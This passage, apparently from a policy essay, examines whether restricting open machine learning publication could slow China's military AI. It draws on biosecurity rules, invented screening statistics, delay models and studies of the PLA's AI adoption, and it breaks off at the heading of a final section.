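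Publication is a minor part of the policy. The drafters suggest, but do not require, that journals consider a stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous research. The ban also does not cover research that the federal government does not fund, and extending it to that research would take a new law. However, universities that receive federal life sciences money must report such work to the government every year.

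The policy also restricts who may do the research. Agencies may not fund life sciences work in a "country of concern", or work abroad by institutions or people the government considers a concern, whatever the subject. This rule covers computing, although the policy otherwise lets researchers design new biological agents on a computer. An American professor with federal money for protein-design software could therefore not share the project with a listed laboratory in China. For AI in biology generally, the White House will only convene a group to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

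Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict or too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such experiments, told reporters it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. Experts warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the policy could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

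In late 2026 the United States is still moving to a new system. The July policy has formally replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review boards. The 2025 suspension stays in place until the guidance and the review body exist. The export controls and the older regulations on who may possess dangerous pathogens continue unchanged. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has also drafted a biosafety policy that would extend its laboratory rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. Comments closed on 19 October, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

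### What machine learning has and lacks

Governments could move away from controlling publication because they had other ways to control biology research. Fouchier's group had to upgrade its laboratory before it could begin, and it needed American funding to do the work. The NSABB noted that American inspectors also checked the laboratories periodically, because the US government regulates possession of H5N1. By the time the manuscripts reached *Science* and *Nature*, officials had missed several better opportunities to ask whether anyone should do the experiments.

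| Where a government can act | Pathogen research | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public funders pay for much of it | Companies pay for much of the leading work |
| Facilities | Registration and inspection for listed pathogens | No licence needed to train a model in the United States |
| Physical inputs | Samples of the pathogen | Advanced chips, in very large numbers for the strongest models |
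| Dangerous objects | Official lists of pathogens and toxins | No comparable list |
| Publication | Journal review, mostly voluntary | Preprints online before review |

Chips are machine learning's closest equivalent to pathogen samples. The few companies that train the strongest models need large data centres that are hard to hide, so a government could find them and set conditions for their work. But most conference papers describe methods that a university group can test on modest hardware, so for these the government has nothing like a pathogen laboratory to inspect.

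Machine learning has nothing like the list of 15 agents either. The closest attempt, the 2025 rule on model weights, relied on training computation, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A vision model for drones and one for farm machinery may use the same method, so a regulator can't separate them by name as it can anthrax and baker's yeast.

Biology's experience with lists is discouraging. The EU's list covered H5N1 but not H7N9, which had just killed dozens of people. The US has now replaced its list with a judgement about likely outcomes, which even scientists who favour tighter control find hard to interpret. A rule on machine learning papers would have to start with that kind of judgement, and most machine learning results are more general than a change to a virus.

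The harms also differ. The NSABB asked whether someone could directly misuse a paper to cause a significant, near-term threat to public health. It feared that a single reader anywhere might start an epidemic. Those who want to keep machine learning research from the PLA worry that a known institution will gradually improve its weapons by reading thousands of papers. Almost no paper at NeurIPS would meet the board's test, so officials could not use it to decide which ones to withhold.

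### Tiered access to biological data

Some biologists now propose to restrict a narrow class of data instead of papers. AI models can learn from genetic sequences and from measurements of what those sequences do, much as language models learn from text. These biologists worry that a model trained on the right data about viruses could help someone make a dangerous virus. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

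*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes the Biosecurity Data Level framework, which sorts pathogen data into five levels according to how much each type would contribute to a dangerous ability if used to train a model. Each level has its own technical restrictions, and the framework includes rules for newly created data. An earlier version, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, so one of the most developed proposals for limiting access to training data came through an open machine learning conference.

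Some AI developers already leave viral data out of their training, but without expert guidance they have to guess which data are risky. Excluding the data may also achieve little, because if they remain on the web, someone else can train the finished model on them, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains. Jaspreet Pannu, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post them where downloads are anonymous.

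Others have suggested how to organise controlled access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the idea to AI models. Developers would match access to each tool's risk, and funders would offer cheap computing to those who host their tools under such controls. A 2026 memo from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, proposes that the federal government build shared infrastructure for controlled access to biological data, which would amount to the system that the NSABB lacked in 2012.

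The scheme is more likely to work for data that do not exist yet. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, focuses on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years, and says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only human pathogens or much more. Restrictions on new data could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, examines how it would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak, when it might have covered much of the new data. Vaccine developers began work in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome appearing online.

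A similar scheme might suit a few kinds of machine learning material, such as an unreleased dataset of labelled military targets, but someone would still have to decide who gets access. The biological proposals are mainly concerned with terrorists and other malicious individuals, whom a check of credentials and institutional ties could often exclude. A researcher at NUDT would have a real post, a record of ordinary publications and a plausible scientific reason to ask, so the people running the scheme would need a separate policy on military laboratories.

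## Could a restriction on machine learning papers be enforced?

The biosecurity board reviewed only two manuscripts on bird flu, whereas NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. The conference's organisers would have to find the worrying ones before anyone could judge them. They could search for papers on military subjects or for authors at military-linked institutions. Either screen could keep some papers off the conference programme, but most of those papers could still be posted online.

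### Which subjects a screen could recognise

Many machine learning conference papers describe general methods, whose military use depends on what readers do with them. Attention, for example, is a technique for calculating how much each part of a model's input matters to every other part. Google researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, around attention in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Engineers now use the same design for satellite images and radar signals.

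An object detector likewise learns to find whatever is labelled in its training pictures. An engineer who replaces photographs of delivery vans with photographs of armoured vehicles gets a military detector without changing the code. In reinforcement learning, the user decides whether the program earns its reward for moving boxes quickly or for getting a fighter aircraft behind its opponent.

Even the PLA's own purchases can be hard to recognise as military. McFaul and colleagues list a contract won by Shanghai Jiao Tong University to study how to control neural network decision modules, and another won by Beijing Jiaotong University for software to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning. A civilian group could publish a paper on either subject.

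Some narrower subjects are easier to sort. Missile guidance and autonomous air combat, in which software flies a fighter against an opponent, have almost no civilian purpose. Multi-target tracking, which means following many moving objects at once without confusing one with another, is harder to sort because air defence, self-driving cars and traffic cameras all need it. A screener could check details such as whether the tracker was tested on radar returns from aircraft or on video of pedestrians.

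But authors choose those details. A laboratory could publish the pedestrian version and keep the radar version to itself, or describe an air combat program as a pursuit game between two agents. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that authors would do this. It identified 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that appeared in public after being rejected or withdrawn. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76, or 17 percent, had different methods or procedures. The flags covered matters such as privacy and fairness as well as harmful uses, and the study could not count projects that authors had abandoned. It still suggests that a screen would lead many authors to change their descriptions more than their work.

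NeurIPS already has a narrow rule against research meant mainly to make weapons more lethal, and it avoids most of these difficulties because it covers so little. The handbook cites a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier as an example of a clear violation. Reviewers have to use their discretion when a paper merely fails to discuss dual-use implications. The review form has eight specific categories of major ethical concern, including environmental impact and deception, but none for military use. The closest category is "safety and security".

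### A screen with numbers

Suppose NeurIPS went further and screened all 21,575 submissions for research that would significantly help a foreign military. Suppose 1 percent of the papers, about 216, met that description, and the screen caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, and 90 percent is generous.

The screen would catch about 194 of the 216 papers of real concern and miss 22. It would also flag 5 percent of the 21,359 harmless papers, or about 1,068. Only 15 percent of the roughly 1,262 flagged papers would be of real concern. Harmless papers outnumber the others by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If NeurIPS rejected every flagged paper without further review, it would turn away more than five harmless papers for each paper of concern it stopped.

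The organisers would therefore need people to read the flagged papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes that a proper review takes two hours and that each paper gets three reviews. At that rate, reviewing the flagged papers would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of one researcher's working time. The table shows how this estimate changes with the assumptions.

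| Assumptions | Papers flagged | Of real concern | Share of flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,262 | 194 | 15% | 7,600 |
| Only 1% of harmless papers wrongly flagged | 408 | 194 | 48% | 2,400 |
| Only 0.1% of submissions of real concern | 1,097 | 19 | 2% | 6,600 |
| The 30,709 submissions of 2026 | 1,796 | 276 | 15% | 10,800 |

This much reading would add about 6 percent to the ordinary reviewing of the 2025 submissions, a burden that a conference could manage. ICLR reviewers already flag papers at a similar rate. Nishi and colleagues counted 1,100 ethics flags in 2026, when the conference had about 19,500 valid submissions.

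Finding qualified readers would be harder. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers asks each one to take up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. Three reviews of each flagged paper would mean 3,786 reviews, enough to occupy about 757 people reading five papers each. A NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers for that year's conference, and they already had other papers to read. Few of them are likely to know which methods a foreign air force lacks, and the government officials who do know could not easily explain their reasons to an unpaid panel. The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers, by contrast, received a classified briefing.

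### Would screeners agree?

NeurIPS has measured how consistently its reviewers notice ethical problems. In 2021 the organisers gave a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 882 of these papers still under review when the first reviews came out. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one match on average, so the flags were not purely random, but each committee missed most of the papers the other flagged.

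A military screen this inconsistent might catch about 30 of the 216 papers instead of 194. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the 2021 flags were surely mistakes that a second committee was right not to repeat. Reviewers would also agree more often if they had a narrower question and clear examples.

The following year's ethics review offers better evidence about false alarms. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers and that the chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. That is only about 1 percent of the year's submissions, the rate in the second row of the table. The true figure may be higher, because all 103 came from the 115 flagged papers for which reviewers had named no specific problem. The chairs also searched for words such as "surveillance"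 and "facial recognition" and found some papers with clear problems that reviewers had missed, but authors could easily avoid such words.

An AI model could do the first reading much more cheaply than people could. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a similar step for ordinary peer review, in which an AI rejects unready papers before anyone reads them, but it would check clarity and basic soundness, not judge the idea. A capable model might well make fewer mistakes than the hypothetical screen. Its designers would still need a set of papers that experts had already sorted by military value, and no agreed set exists.

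Automated checks can still require a lot of human work. In 2026, ICLR used software to find references to publications that did not exist, and it produced many false positives, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. Reviewers can search for a publication to see whether it exists, but they have no similar way to check whether a paper on multi-agent planning would help the PLA.

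Screening would also create a list of the papers experts considered most useful to a foreign military. A conference could leave those papers publicly unlabeled, as NeurIPS does with papers it sends for ethics review, but it would still have to store the list on a computer system, which could be breached. During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions.

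### Screening by institution

Conferences can check where authors work much more easily than what their papers might be used for. OpenReview holds each author's declared affiliations, so a program could compare them with a list of restricted institutions on the day submissions close. The conference has to run this check separately, because double-blind review hides affiliations from reviewers and area chairs. ICLR did not notice the blocked institute behind *cadrille* until April, after accepting the paper.

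The check depends on authors making accurate declarations. NeurIPS tells them to list every affiliation, including a one-day-a-week consultancy, and may reject a paper without review if an author's profile is out of date. But OpenReview automatically activates new profiles with an institutional email address, and a researcher with posts at two universities can register from either one. The funding statement might reveal a PLA grant, but authors write that themselves too, and only after acceptance.

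Authors currently have little reason to hide a position at NUDT, but they would have a strong one if declaring it led to rejection. The rule would then catch mostly honest authors, and NeurIPS would lose some of the information it needs to prevent conflicts of interest. Other researchers could report an omission because author profiles are public, but only if they knew about the second position.

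The rule would also affect co-authors who have no connection to the listed institution. NeurIPS does not let anyone add or remove authors after the abstract deadline, so a team of nine with one colleague at a barred institute can't save its paper by dropping that person once the organisers object. A team that knows the rule can leave the colleague's name off from the start. This would deny the colleague credit without ending the collaboration, and outsiders would know less about who works with whom.

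Institutions are also hard to identify by name. Beihang University also publishes as the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The defence electronics group CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, according to McFaul and colleagues. They also describe iFlytek Digital, which won more of the PLA's AI contracts than any other company without declared state ownership. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that has been on the Entity List since 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives, a connection that a program matching names would miss.

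Even if every author reported their affiliations completely and honestly, a restriction based on US lists would miss most of the PLA's AI suppliers, because they are on no US list. Organisers could write their own list of every university that has sold AI to the PLA. That list would include Tsinghua University, which KrASIA reports was the most common affiliation among authors of accepted NeurIPS papers in 2025, and would exclude many researchers who have never worked for the armed forces.

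### Papers that appear elsewhere

A paper may already be public as a preprint by the time it reaches either kind of screen. NeurIPS could forbid authors to post preprints before review, but those who cared more about publishing quickly than about the conference would post them anyway.

A government would therefore have to screen preprint servers too. arXiv receives more new articles in a month, across all subjects, than NeurIPS received for its 2025 conference. If arXiv refused a paper, its author could post it on a code-sharing site or a server in another country.

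A restriction on the main track alone would leave open other ways to present work at NeurIPS. The 21,575 submissions were all to the main track, but the conference also has separate tracks for datasets and position papers, and it hosted 63 workshops in 2025. In 2026 a journal track lets researchers present 88 papers from three journals at the conference (NeurIPS, 2026).

Authors can also try again at another conference. Suppose three conferences each caught 90 percent of the papers of real concern, with independent errors. The chance that all three would catch a particular paper is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the paper would have about a 27 percent chance of getting past at least one. In practice the screens would probably tend to miss the same papers, which would lower that figure, but authors could raise it by rewording the paper after each rejection.

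Conferences could cooperate to enforce a restriction. NeurIPS already gives its sister conferences the names of people caught rigging reviews, and Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Such cooperation would work only among the conferences that agreed to it.

### Rules stop at the border

A government can compel only the organisations and people under its jurisdiction. US law is unusually powerful here because NeurIPS, ICLR and OpenReview are all American, and it applies to them even when they operate abroad or online. Neuromatch (2026), an American non-profit that runs online courses in neuroscience and machine learning, had an OFAC licence to enrol students and pay teaching assistants in Iran. OFAC refused to renew it in April 2026. A Canadian organisation offering the same courses would not ordinarily have needed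 the licence.

Holding the NeurIPS meeting in Sydney therefore changes little. Moving the foundation would change more, and during the dispute in March some researchers suggested that it leave US jurisdiction, according to The Transmitter. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called moving conferences abroad a "natural solution" as the United States becomes more authoritarian.

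Moving a conference's legal home out of the United States would be slow and would not remove every restriction. A new foundation under, say, Swiss law would not be a US person, but its American board members and reviewers still would be. It would need software other than OpenReview, or an assurance that OpenReview could lawfully handle papers from blocked institutions. It might also have to assign those papers to non-Americans. Organisers are unlikely to do all this for a few Russian papers, but they would have a much stronger reason if the United States barred Chinese universities in general.

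Researchers can submit to conferences in other countries without waiting for NeurIPS to move. China's main association of scientists encouraged them to do so in March by redirecting its travel money. If they did, the American restriction would still be in force but would apply to fewer papers.

Several governments could adopt a common rule, but the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would first have to give up its exemption for public information. China is not a member and would have no reason to enforce a rule aimed at its own armed forces.

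### What an imperfect rule could still do

Supporters of restrictions can reply that even an imperfectly enforced rule could hinder military laboratories, deny them prestige and recruits, and discourage the most direct forms of help. The evidence for these effects varies.

Conferences can punish people who break their rules. ICML allowed some of its 2026 reviewers to use AI language models and forbade others from using them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference caught 398 reviewers breaking rules they had agreed to, and rejected 497 papers on which they were authors, about 2 percent of all submissions. If a conference threatened the same penalty for hiding an affiliation, some authors would take it seriously. But ICML was policing its own review process and had the reviews to examine, whereas an undeclared job at a laboratory in Changsha might leave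 no trace that a conference could find.

A short list of barred organisations could cover a meaningful part of the PLA's AI work. McFaul and colleagues found that 25 organisations, fewer than 2 percent of the winners, received 23 percent of the contracts. Many of the largest suppliers are state arms companies and well-known defence universities, which organisers could easily identify. These organisations would lose reviews and a place on the programme, but their staff could still read everyone else's papers.

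Researchers excluded from NeurIPS would probably lose prestige, at least at first, because Chinese institutions have counted NeurIPS papers when judging careers. But those institutions can stop counting them, as China's association of scientists did for its own projects in March. If Chinese institutions rewarded papers at other conferences instead, exclusion from NeurIPS would harm a researcher's career less.

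Chinese commercial technology companies recruit at NeurIPS. KrASIA reports that at the 2025 meeting, which had about 25,000 attendees, ByteDance was a leading sponsor and had a recruiting booth, and Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou were looking for Chinese graduates of American universities. The report does not mention any military laboratory recruiting there. Organisers could refuse booths and sponsorship to listed organisations without screening any papers, but it isn't clear that the laboratories of most concern use either.

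The evidence is strongest for deterring direct help. In September 2024 a House committee reported that federally funded research had reached Chinese institutions with ties to the defence industry. McFaul and colleagues note that the University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley ended its own with Tsinghua. This kind of pressure avoids most of the problems with screening papers, because a university knows which institutions it has agreements with and can end them. It can also end a good deal of civilian work, since both Chinese universities do far more than supply the PLA.

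## Would restricting open research slow military AI?

Even if every conference enforced a restriction, it would slow the PLA only if it held back something that the PLA needed and could not soon get elsewhere. An engineer at NUDT who uses a method from a NeurIPS paper may not finish a weapon much sooner because of it. A university in Beijing might have published the same method a month later, or the weapon might have had to wait for test data anyway.

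### How long a withheld paper delays a weapon

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models decisions to release or withhold AI models. Commey assumes that a rival denied a model has the same chance each month of obtaining an adequate substitute through its own research, theft, a foreign competitor's release or several other routes. If the routes are independent, the overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

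The same arithmetic works for a method in a paper. Suppose a laboratory would need two years on average to discover a withheld method on its own, two years to get it from contacts abroad and one year to find it in another country's publications. These rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 per year add up to 2, so the laboratory would wait six months on average.

The weapon may be delayed by less than six months, because it also needs data, testing and trained users. Suppose these take D years whether or not the laboratory has the method, and that without the paper the laboratory would wait an average of w years for the method. Withholding the paper then delays the weapon only if the wait exceeds D years. If the laboratory's chance of obtaining the method stays constant over time, the average delay is w × e^(−D/w).

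| Average wait for the method (w) | Delay if all else is ready now | Delay if all else takes 1 year | Delay if all else takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 25 days | Less than a day |
| 1 year | 1 year | 4.4 months | 18 days |
| 5 years | 5 years | 4.1 years | 2.7 years |

These inputs are invented, but they show why people disagree. Withholding a method does little to delay a laboratory that is close to the frontier and has years of other work to do, but it greatly delays one that is far behind. The formula holds only if the laboratory can do the other work while it waits. A navy can label pictures of ships before it has the newest detector, but it can't train officers to use a planning assistant that doesn't exist yet. In the second case, the weapon is delayed for as long as the navy has to wait for the method.

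### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe the factors that determine whether AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language model in 2019, when many researchers were defending openness with arguments from computer security.

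An attacker gains less from a paper if it would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession", or if it lacks the skills, equipment or data to use the paper. Publication therefore helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply an idea but could not have discovered it. Which attackers fall in that zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight matters most to strong laboratories that came close to finding it themselves, while code helps weaker ones, and model weights help those that can't afford to train a model.

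How much publication helps defenders also depends on how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to distribute. A software company can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. By contrast, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either to protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, because misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

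Shevlane and Dafoe's framework fits armed forces imperfectly, because it leaves out military instability and because both sides in a war attack and defend. But its questions about whether an attacker already has the knowledge and can use it apply directly to the PLA.

### A ship detector

*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese dataset that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found on a public website in August 2023. The dataset contains 608 pictures of American and allied warships, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers of American destroyers. Someone apparently at ShanghaiTech University posted it, probably by accident. Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether it came from a naval project or from a student hoping to impress an employer.

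Gupta and colleagues used the dataset to train YOLOv8, a freely downloadable object detector. On the dataset's own test pictures, it scored 0.926 out of 1 on a standard measure that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. On pictures rendered from a 3D model of a destroyer at sea, the score fell to 0.45. The detector found only about a quarter of the radars and launchers, although 87 percent of its detections were correct. It did worse still from satellite-like angles. Some of the drop may come from the artificial pictures, but the researchers thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model.

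A Chinese laboratory would have had a good detector without any American paper, since Chinese developers publish their own open detection software, which it could easily use. It lacked realistic drone and satellite pictures of destroyers, and a conference paper on detection does not supply those. Withholding the next such paper would therefore delay a laboratory like this one very little. Publishing it would not help the US Navy much either, because a better detector does not make ships harder to find.

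Open research could still matter at a later stage. Gupta and colleagues expect that a small set of real images, combined with modern pre-training and fine-tuning methods, could turn the weak model into a powerful one. Researchers publish most of those methods openly.

### A way of training reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper describing the training. The central technique is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. DeepSeek also released the weights under a permissive licence, along with six smaller models. Commey notes that the release put capable reasoning models beyond any single American laboratory's control.

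OpenAI's secrecy about its method therefore gave it a public lead of about four months. OpenAI later said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, so R1 may not have been a fully independent discovery. Either way, restricting American conference papers would not have prevented R1.

DeepSeek was too capable to fall in the Goldilocks zone. A PLA institute that can adapt a language model but could not afford to train one does fall in it. But such an institute needs the model's weights, which Chinese companies give away.

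### What holds the PLA back

PLA writers describe several obstacles that better methods alone would not remove. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025.

Many of the articles report a lack of real-world data. Sensors work poorly under water, and the PLA has few records of complex air combat from which a model could learn. The writers propose collecting more data, measuring things the same way across systems and generating artificial data. They also want algorithms that need less data, including smaller models and models that engineers can fine-tune on a few examples. Open research probably helps the PLA most with these algorithms, because learning from little data is a standard subject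 at machine learning conferences.

PLA writers also worry about the people who will use AI. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle with tasks such as judging a situation or making their own decisions. Officers who use AI must also judge its advice. One proposal is to send personnel to work on major civilian construction projects that use AI, to gain practical experience.

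Others doubt that commanders could trust the systems. They warn that models invent facts, that an enemy could feed them fake signals or exploit hidden backdoors, and that officers may stop looking at information the software leaves out.

Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of faster battlefield decisions and teams of cooperating machines, with no evidence of working applications. These findings are limited evidence of what the PLA can do, because armed forces keep their best systems secret and journal articles may not match what units do.

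Other work suggests that these problems are not unique to China. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that AI often fails in conditions that its training or testing did not cover. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and peacetime tests may not reveal the problem. Gupta and colleagues add that even leading militaries struggle to turn the research they fund into equipment their forces can use.

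Procurement requests show what the PLA wants more clearly than what it has, because a request is not evidence that a supplier delivered a working system. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to identify the PLA's priorities in command, intelligence and targeting.

Chips limit what a unit can do with a model it has downloaded. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 AI processors. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

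### Two theories of how military technology spreads

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

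*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies this "adoption capacity" theory to AI. Technology with commercial uses spreads quickly, because companies in many countries have reasons to copy it. If armed forces can build on commercial AI, no country will keep a lead for long. If the most important systems have no civilian equivalent, as may be true of battle-coordination software, early adopters will keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz also expected open-source releases and open publication to speed up copying.

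On this theory, withholding papers would make commercial methods somewhat more expensive to copy, but companies would still want to copy them, and armed forces would find it just as hard to reorganise. A restriction would have the most effect on methods that only armed forces need, but few of those are likely to appear at open conferences.

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technology does not spread quickly or narrow the gap between armed forces. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change warfare. The US Navy needed about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armed forces that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry benefited most.

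Russia is Ding and Dafoe's main example of a country that could not keep up with military electrification. Its army trained scientists and bought large amounts of electrical equipment, but Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could follow Russian communications in detail. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe concede that one case proves little, and software can spread faster than generators and cables.

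If they are right, the PLA's prospects depend mostly on China's civilian AI industry, which is large and already sells to it. Losing access to particular papers would make little difference. In an interview summarised in CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding advises the United States to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to technology. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, and recommends training more AI engineers.

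### The case for restriction

A supporter of restriction can accept much of this and still argue that open research speeds up the PLA. Papers and code train people, including students at military universities who go on to work in weapons laboratories. Under Ding and Dafoe's own theory, an armed force's ability to exploit a general-purpose technology depends on a large supply of competent engineers.

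Papers also make catching up cheaper. Readers learn which of many plausible ideas worked, and often at what scale, so they can skip the experiments that failed. Even a laboratory that could eventually have discovered the method itself saves money and researchers' time, which it can spend on data and testing.

Finally, small gains compound. If a thousand papers each improved a system by 0.05 percent, the combined improvement would be about 65 percent, but an official who judged the papers one at a time would find that none of them mattered. Shevlane and Dafoe make a related point when they tell researchers not to excuse a risky paper on the grounds that someone else will soon publish it, and to ask instead what rule they would like the whole field to follow.

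That advice suits a field whose members can act together. The United States can bind its own researchers, but Chinese institutions now produce about as much of the work at a leading conference as American ones do. If the United States alone restricted publication, Chinese engineers would still learn from their colleagues' papers, while American engineers would lose access to the withheld American ones. The argument from small gains therefore supports an agreement among all the main countries much better than it supports a rule that one country adopts alone.

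### The bills in Congress

Some supporters of restriction in Congress want a near-complete separation from Chinese AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. According to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), the bill would ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions and stop American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies. Hawley argued that American superiority requires "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

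Gupta and Reddie (2025), two of the researchers behind the destroyer study, warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage America's own technical lead. In July 2026 the bill was still before the Senate Judiciary Committee, with Hawley as its only sponsor and no amendments (LegiScan, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, 2025). Unless Congress passes it, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

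Members of the House Select Committee on China want narrower limits, aimed at taxpayer-funded research. In October 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, released a report supporting the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act and answering its critics. The report draws on the committee's investigations, federal prosecutions and other enforcement, and inspectors general's findings, according to the committee's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). Such evidence can show that particular collaborations or grants helped Chinese institutions, but it reveals much less about what anyone gained by reading a public paper.

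The SIRA Act had not become law when the committee published the report. Congress often puts research security rules into the annual defence authorisation act, as it did with the 1286 list. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the versions of the 2027 act that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

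### Secrecy and distillation

American companies already withhold much of their best work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Gupta and colleagues observe that almost all organisations closely guard their data, and that even Meta and Google, which released the weights of Llama and Gemma, did not release the training data. A restriction on conference papers would therefore mostly affect university research and work that the leading companies did not think worth withholding.

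The companies' secrecy gives a rough idea of what withholding research can achieve. In hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026, the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In tests from 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, so the PLA's suppliers can probably get comparable abilities at home within a similar time. Commey cautions that a gap between release dates does not measure how long a particular adversary needs to put a capability to use. Supporters of restriction can also reply that the gap would be longer if Chinese developers could not build on the open literature.

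Some of the catching up may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model but no paper about how it works. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that an American official called distillation the main reason for China's progress, while people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one of several factors.

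If the official is right, restricting access to American models would slow Chinese AI most, and conference rules would have little effect. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese laboratories must be doing more of the work themselves, which weakens the case for restricting papers, or learning it from open research, which strengthens the case.

### Evidence that could settle the question

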